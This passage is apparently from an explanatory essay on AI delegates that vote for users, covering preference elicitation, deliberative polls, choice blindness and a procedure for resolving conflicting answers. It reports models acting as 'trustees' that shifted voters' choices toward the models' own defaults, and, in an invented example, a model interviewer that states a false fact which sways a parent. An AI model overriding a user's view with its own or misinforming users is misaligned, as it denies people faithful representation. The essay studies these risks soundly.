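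The experiment had 181 participants, about half of whom had the interview. It detected no effect on average support for the three proposals. The estimate was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 90% confidence interval that probably runs from −0.22 to 0.13 (the printed table seems to have some figures in the wrong columns). This is mildly reassuring, but people gave their final views about a week after the interview, by which time an immediate shift might have faded. The sample was also too small to rule out a shift on any one issue. On the minimum wage, the interval runs from −0.73 to 0.27 points, which includes a change as large as the 0.35 points that Austin and colleagues found on immigration.

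### A design that combines them

A builder can get most of the benefits of conversation without letting it affect the answers that matter most. One workable design has six parts:

1. Everyone first answers a fixed core of questions on a form. These cover the decisions the delegate is most likely to face, how sure the person is and how much each issue matters. Each question has passed a test of frame sensitivity and comes with a fixed definition of any unclear term.
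2. The model then follows up with probes from an approved list. It can choose which probe to use but can't reword it. Everyone gets the same number, and any probe that challenges supporters has a counterpart for opponents.
3. Free questions come last. The model can use them to collect reasons and find issues that the core missed, but nothing it learns can overwrite a core answer automatically.
4. A limit on consecutive questions about one topic keeps the model from fixating.
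5. The builder freezes the model version and the prompt, and repeats the tests before changing either.
6. The software logs every probe, free question, added fact and departure from the script.

The order of the fixed and free questions matters most. The Stanford students' agents learned only from free conversation, so any influence from that conversation could affect everything in the file. If the core questions come first, the free questions can't influence the core answers, though they can still affect the reasons the delegate gives and its guesses about other issues. The form also serves as the audit's baseline.

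Freezing the model can be difficult. Li and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4, but they warn that its developer periodically retires old versions. Builders can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. One such model, Mixtral, did about as well as GPT-4 at learning which articles people liked, even though it tended to stay on a single topic.

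The builder can also check how well the delegate has learned a person's views by holding back a few core questions. After the free questions, the delegate predicts the person's answers to the held-back questions, and the person then answers them without seeing the predictions. This keeps people from agreeing with whatever summary they see. Ten questions are too few to measure one delegate's accuracy well, because a delegate that is right 62% of the time will often score anywhere from three to nine out of ten. Across a few hundred users, the average score is reliable, and the builder can compare it with the score from simply predicting the majority answer.

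The design has drawbacks. A form is a dull way to start, and some people will leave before the conversation begins. Those who stay may stick to their first answers, so the free questions may reveal less than they would without the form.

Nobody has tested this combination on a working delegate. A builder could test it at launch by giving the free questions to a random half of users, then asking everyone the core questions again. If the free questions shifted the core answers, the builder could restrict the model to the approved probes until a new version passed the test.

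## Deciding which changed answers a delegate may act on

A launch test of this kind measures how the free questions affect users on average. But the delegate votes for each user separately, and it will sometimes have two different answers from the same person. Suppose a parent ticks "somewhat in favour" of the social media ban on the form and, twenty minutes later, tells the interviewer that they would vote against it. The parent gave both answers, so checking the transcript for recording errors won't determine which one the delegate should use.

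### The case for the earlier answer

On one view, the delegate's job is to record what people want, so it should act on the answer they gave before the conversation. The standard behind this view appears in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a dissertation on software agents that act for citizens. Gudiño-Rosero argues that an agent must represent a citizen's preferences accurately enough before it can extend that citizen's participation.

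The dissertation tests agents by how well they predict choices people have already made. Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a simple rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. Low and colleagues describe a related standard from other researchers, under which an agent should reach the same collective outcome the person would have reached.

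If the delegate's job is to record people's views, an interviewer that changes an answer oversteps, like a clerk who argues with voters before handing them a ballot. The earlier answer also has a practical advantage, because the builder has tested the question that produced it.

But when a person has given two different answers, the delegate can't use a standard of accuracy to decide which one to match. The earlier answer may also have been little more than a guess, as it often is for people with no settled view.

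### The case that no untouched answer exists

Many psychologists would add that the form also influenced the opinion it recorded. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise research by Paul Slovic and others which found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. What they prefer can depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read its survival rates than when they read its death rates, although the odds were identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that elicitation is "itself an intervention in preference formation".

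Revel and Pénigaud make a similar point about voting. A secret ballot protects people from pressure, while a public one makes them accountable for their choice. The two can produce different results, and neither is obviously what voters really want.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) goes further and argues that agents should help people construct preferences. For example, someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole, can't say what depth they want. An agent can simply ask about some features, such as price, but people need to see examples or get an explanation before they can answer about others.

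In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. Current models seem poor at giving this kind of help. When five leading models each spent up to five turns with simulated shoppers, none led the shopper to the right item more than 56% of the time.

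Policies can also have features that people don't know about. A parent who has never heard of age verification can't say whether they would accept a ban that depends on it. If the delegate only asks questions, without explaining age verification, it may record a guess.

But the comparison with shopping leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that people change their minds. Saracay and colleagues assume that the shopper has a target item from the start, that the conversation only makes them aware of more of its features, and that they never revise a preference, though the researchers acknowledge that real people do. Their sweater study also counted any stated preference as a success, without testing whether a differently worded explanation would have led to a different one. The argument therefore supports helping a parent who ticked "no opinion", but it doesn't cover a parent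 who changed their answer from yes to no.

Even if the questions influence every answer, some changes may be better than others. Kanwal and Tran want people's preferences to develop in ways those people endorse on reflection, based on good information and within limits on manipulation. They also distinguish short-term wants and practical goals from a person's identity and values. A parent might change their mind about the means, for example by coming to doubt that a ban would work, while still wanting to protect children. A delegate could store the value and the doubt separately, so that a change in one doesn't overwrite the other.

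### The case for informed reflection

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed *deliberative polling* at Stanford, welcomes changes of view if they come from a good process. In a deliberative poll, the organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they poll the citizens again. Fishkin calls the result the public's "considered judgement", meaning what people would think if they had a better chance to consider the issue.

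On this view, the later answer is better if the process in between was fair. Hewitt and colleagues defend the process by arguing that people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Participants also learn about the issue, and those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise as good.

Fishkin's claim is about what a public would think under better conditions, whereas a delegate votes for one person as they are. Revel and Pénigaud note that nobody can attribute the participants' considered judgement to the whole population, because most people never took part in the discussion. A delegate's user has taken part, so that objection doesn't apply. But a user chatting with an AI doesn't hear from fellow citizens who disagree or from competing experts, and the AI's briefing may not be balanced.

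The table applies the three positions to the ban. Its entries are inferences, because none of these writers gives rules for a delegate that holds two answers.

| What happened | Earlier answer governs | Preferences are constructed | Informed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No opinion" became "against" after an explanation | Abstain | Vote against | Vote against if the explanation was balanced |
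| "In favour" became "against" after a true and relevant fact | Vote in favour | Vote against if the person endorses the change on reflection | Vote against if the person also heard the other side |
| "In favour" became "against" after a one-sided question | Vote in favour | Neither answer has priority | Ask again after a fairer discussion |

The positions differ most when a true and relevant fact changed the answer. Someone who wants the delegate to act as a recorder would ignore what the parent has learned, while someone who values reflection would want to know what else the parent heard. Whether a chat with an AI can ever count as informed reflection is partly an empirical question.

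### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues designed *DeliberationBench* to test whether chatbots move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 people chatted with an AI about either policy or travel. The 65 policy proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout, and the policy chats lasted ten minutes on average.

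Average opinion on a proposal tended to shift in the same direction after a policy chat as it had after a deliberative poll. This association was statistically significant for proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). It also held when the researchers analysed people separately by party or by initial attitude.

People's answers had moved closer together in the polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the policy chats it rose by about 0.1, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, which the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

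They found no link with the polls' results in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), and concluded that discussing the issue caused the link in the policy group. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third the size of the policy group, so its averages were noisier and a real link would have been harder to detect. A stronger test would compare the two links directly, instead of noting that only one was significant.

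Agreement in direction also doesn't show that people changed their minds for good reasons. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may change people's views in quite different ways from deliberative polls. If most of the shifts in the polls favoured one political side, a chatbot that pushed everybody towards that side would match the polls just as well as one that informed people fairly.

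The biggest limitation for a delegate is that the comparison uses averages, which can hide people who moved the other way. Even if a chatbot moves average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, the delegate has no reason to accept or reject any one person's new answer on that basis.

A builder can still use the comparison as a warning. If a dialogue keeps moving people in the opposite direction from deliberative polls on the same proposals, someone should read the transcripts to find out why. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences this way rather than training models to match the polls, since a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

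### Letting the delegate judge

A delegate with two conflicting answers could decide which one serves its user better. Political theorists have long debated whether representatives should make such judgements for their constituents. In their terms, a *delegate* votes as the constituents would, and a *trustee* follows their own judgement. (A governance delegate, in the sense used so far, could be either.) Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

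Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in the two roles. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. In the delegate role, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. In the trustee role, it estimated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for the person, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

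In one version of the trustee role, the model gave an estimate for each of six five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, and the researchers combined them as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

They did this for both options and counted the option with the higher total as the vote. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the distant future. For example, a model might score a vote for the social media ban at 40 in the first period and 70 in the second, and a vote against it at 60 and then 45. Counting only these two periods, the totals with α at 0.5 are 75 and 82.5, so the trustee votes against the ban. With α at 1, they are 110 and 105, so it votes in favour. The vote therefore depends on the model's estimates of the person's future and on the value of α, which somebody else chose.

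On ten contested issues, such as the minimum wage and abortion, the trustee role moved votes towards the models' default stance. Across the four models, 57% to 65% of votes matched the default in the delegate role, compared with 72% to 83% when the trustee gave most weight to the long term. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

The change was largest for fictional Republicans, whose votes matched the default 19% of the time in the delegate role and 62% in the trustee role. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

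The trustee role looked more useful on five issues where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions, because votes generally moved towards the experts' position. But the models' default stance already matched the experts on all five, so the experiment can't show whether the models weighed the evidence well or just fell back on their defaults.

The voters were fictional, so nobody could check whether either role represented them well, and the models are now several generations old. The exact figures may not apply to current delegates, but a delegate that chooses between the parent's two answers by judging which is wiser may still accept the changes that fit its default stance and dismiss the others as noise. A fixed rule that ignores which side a change favours avoids this. Fulay and colleagues argue that builders should tell users explicitly if a system relies on its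 own judgement in this way.

### Why a user's approval is weak evidence

The obvious alternative is to ask the user. Revel and Pénigaud rely on this in their proposal for *AI Reflectors*, systems that would prompt people to reflect on their views and then summarise opinion across a group. Each person would finish when they judged that the model had fully captured and accurately expressed their view.

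Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people often accept a record of views they never expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people fill in a paper survey on moral questions, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers before asking them to discuss the survey. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

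Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether such mistakes last. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, they secretly altered participants' answers on political issues and asked them to confirm the answers. In the first experiment, participants corrected only half of the alterations. When the researchers asked again later in the session, participants' views had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given reasons for "their" answer. The second experiment had the same results.

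If delegates' users behave similarly, their approval is useful evidence that a record is right, but far from proof. Suppose 10 of every 100 records are wrong, and users correct half of the wrong ones and approve all of the right ones. They then approve 95 records, of which 5 are wrong, so about 5% of approved records are wrong, compared with 10% of all records before review.

Unlike in these experiments, nobody falsified the parent's answer. The closest parallel is a delegate that reads back a summary the model got wrong. The 2018 results suggest that asking "why?" at that point could turn the model's mistake into the parent's real view. A delegate should therefore ask people to confirm or correct the record first, and ask for their reasons only once it is settled.

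People may also misjudge which kind of record represents them best. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written descriptions with choices as ways to convey preferences to an AI. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as their written description did, yet people often picked the less accurate method. The experiment wasn't about politics, but it suggests that a delegate should show users how it would vote on particular proposals rather than ask whether a paragraph about their values sounds right.

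Approval also gives the delegate permission to act, and choice blindness doesn't remove that permission. If the parent has seen both answers side by side and says "vote against", the delegate should vote against, even if there are signs that the interview caused the change. Refusing would mean overruling the parent for their own good, as a trustee would.

### Tests that don't rely on approval

Many users won't give such a clear instruction, so the delegate needs other evidence about whether a new answer is stable and well founded.

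A delegate can test a changed answer by asking again with the opposite framing. If the parent turned against the ban after a question about state power, the delegate can ask again, this time starting from children's mental health. A parent who is still against the ban probably wasn't just reacting to the earlier question. However, if the delegate asks straight away, the parent may repeat the answer only to be consistent.

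Waiting helps with that, and it also shows whether the change lasts. Persuasion by AI models mostly fades within months, so an answer that returns to its old value after a few weeks was probably a temporary effect of the conversation. But a lasting change can still have a bad cause, since people in the choice blindness experiments kept views that began with a trick for at least a week. A change with a good cause can also be brief, for instance if the person later learns something else.

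Both tests can give the wrong result by chance. Someone with no view who picks a side at random will repeat the new answer half of the time if the delegate asks once more. If it asks twice more, they will repeat it both times with a probability of one quarter. The tests can also fail people who have really changed their minds. With the noise assumed in the audit example, someone whose settled view is 3 (slightly against) on the seven-point scale would tick 4 or higher about 27% of the time.

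The delegate's software can also check whether the change rests on accurate information. It can log every factual claim the model added between the two answers and compare each one with the fixed briefing. This check matters because people are bad at noticing false claims in conversation. It won't catch a one-sided selection of true facts, so an auditor also needs to look at which side the added claims helped.

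| Test | What it can catch | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves the record | Some recording errors | Errors the person didn't notice |
| The answer survives the opposite framing | Reactions to one question's wording | Views that rest on a false fact |
| The answer lasts | Politeness and persuasion that fades | Lasting changes that began with an error |
| The facts are accurate | False claims by the model | A one-sided selection of true facts |

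A delegate should combine these tests, since each misses something that another can catch. It can run two at once by asking again after a delay with the opposite framing. If the answer flips, the delegate can't tell whether the wording or the delay caused the change, but it knows the answer isn't stable enough to act on.

### From two answers to one vote

The procedure below puts these tests in order. It assumes that the person answered a fixed form before the conversation.

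1. Compare the votes that the two answers would lead to. If they are the same, keep the answer from the form and store any new reasons beside it.
2. If the votes differ, check the facts that the model added between the two answers, and prepare a correction if any were wrong or one-sided.
3. Show the person both answers, in random order, with the date, the question and their own words for each. Include any correction, but no summary by the model.
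4. Let the person choose the earlier answer, the later answer, "I'm not sure" or "you misunderstood me".
5. Ask again on the form after a week or more, with the rival wording.
6. Vote according to the latest answer if it agrees with the person's choice in step 4 or, if they were unsure or didn't reply, with the answer they gave in conversation. If it doesn't agree, ask the person directly.
7. If the person never answers the second form, follow any clear choice they made in step 4. If they made none, abstain.
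8. Tell the person how the delegate voted and why, and invite them to correct it.

The "you misunderstood me" option follows a suggestion by Low and colleagues that platforms distinguish "my agent got this wrong" from "I have changed my mind". Only the first is a recording error. The delegate should fix it at once, search its other records for the same mistake, and skip the repeated question if the corrected record matches the form. A change of mind doesn't mean the delegate's earlier votes were wrong when cast.

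The person's final choice should reach the delegate without a model interpreting it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a similar safeguard in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. AI and human experts had helped prepare joint statements and could have introduced errors or bias, so all participants voted on every statement at the end. They rated their agreement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The software counted these votes by fixed rules, with no AI inference.

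Abstaining is the cautious choice for one person, but many abstentions can change the result of a vote. Suppose 1,000 people have delegates, of whom 400 are firmly for the ban, 360 are firmly against it and 240 have given conflicting answers. If those 240 had to choose, 90 would vote for the ban and 150 against, and it would lose by 490 to 510. If their delegates all abstain, it passes by 400 to 360. The organisers should publish how many delegates abstained because of conflicting answers, and could postpone the vote if that number is larger than the margin.

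### Getting people to come back

All of this depends on people replying, and the results from Habermolt are discouraging. Few users had ever revised an opinion, and Low and colleagues report that 82% of opinions had no revisions. Low and Duys write that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. They suggest this is partly because people don't bother to check their agent if the outcome won't change anything. Users might pay more attention if the vote were binding, but nobody has tested this.

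People made few corrections, but Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agent what it had got wrong. About half of these followed an email asking the user to review an action, so those don't show what people do unprompted. Some users wanted to weaken a claim, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a position the agent had left out, or to replace expert jargon with plainer language. A choice between "for" and "against" would have captured little of this, so a correction screen needs to let users change the strength of a view and add conditions to it.

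Asking the agent to rewrite the opinion didn't always help. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Three of the 12 exchanges ended without a saved correction, and in two of the other nine the user substantially edited the agent's draft by hand. People should therefore be able to type a correction that the software stores word for word.

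Low and colleagues propose asking for corrections while people are already using the platform, sending more frequent reminders, and making extra efforts when the risk of misrepresentation is high. The procedure above also saves people's attention, but does so by contacting them only when two answers would lead to different votes. Low and colleagues also propose dividing an agent's memory into separate entries, each linked to the opinions it influenced, so that a user who corrects one entry can find every opinion that relied on it.

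If most people still don't reply, the rule for silence will determine most of the disputed votes. Someone who thinks the earlier answer governs would use it instead of abstaining, because the person gave it on a tested form and never withdrew it. That is reasonable if the conversation only weakened the person's support. But if the parent has said "I'd vote against", a vote in favour would contradict the last thing they told the delegate, so abstaining is safer. A builder can avoid some of this dispute by asking people at sign-up which rule the delegate should follow if they don't reply.

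### The parent's vote

In this invented example, a parents' association will vote on the 30th on whether to support the social media ban. Members who can't attend may send a delegate.

On the 1st, the parent ticks 5 out of 7 on the form, "somewhat in favour", and adds that they are not very sure. In the free conversation that follows, the model asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. It then says that under a ban every user would have to upload an identity document. The parent replies, "I'm not giving my passport to a social media company. I'd vote against that." The model saves "opposes a ban".

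The two answers would lead to different votes, so the software checks the log. According to the briefing, platforms could also verify age in other ways, which means the model's claim was wrong. On the 3rd, the parent gets a message with both answers, their own words and the correction, and chooses "I'm not sure".

On the 14th, the delegate sends the question again on the form, this time starting with children's mental health. The parent ticks 3, "somewhat against", and writes in the comment box, "They can check ages however they like. It should be up to parents."

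The parent has now opposed the ban for nearly two weeks, and still opposed it after the false claim was corrected and when the question was framed the opposite way. On the 30th, the delegate votes against supporting the ban. It gives parents' choice as the reason and doesn't mention the passport, because the parent's objection no longer depends on it. The software deletes the passport remark from the reasons it may use in later votes, then sends the parent a short report with a link for corrections.

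The delegate has better reason to use the parent's latest answer than the first, because the parent gave the latest one on the same kind of form after seeing the correction, and was unsure of the first when they gave it. Someone who thinks the earlier answer governs could still object that the parent might never have turned against the ban without the interview, and no test on one parent can rule that out.

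The delegate would have abstained if the parent had ignored both messages, or if they had ticked 5 again on the 14th and not replied when it asked them directly.
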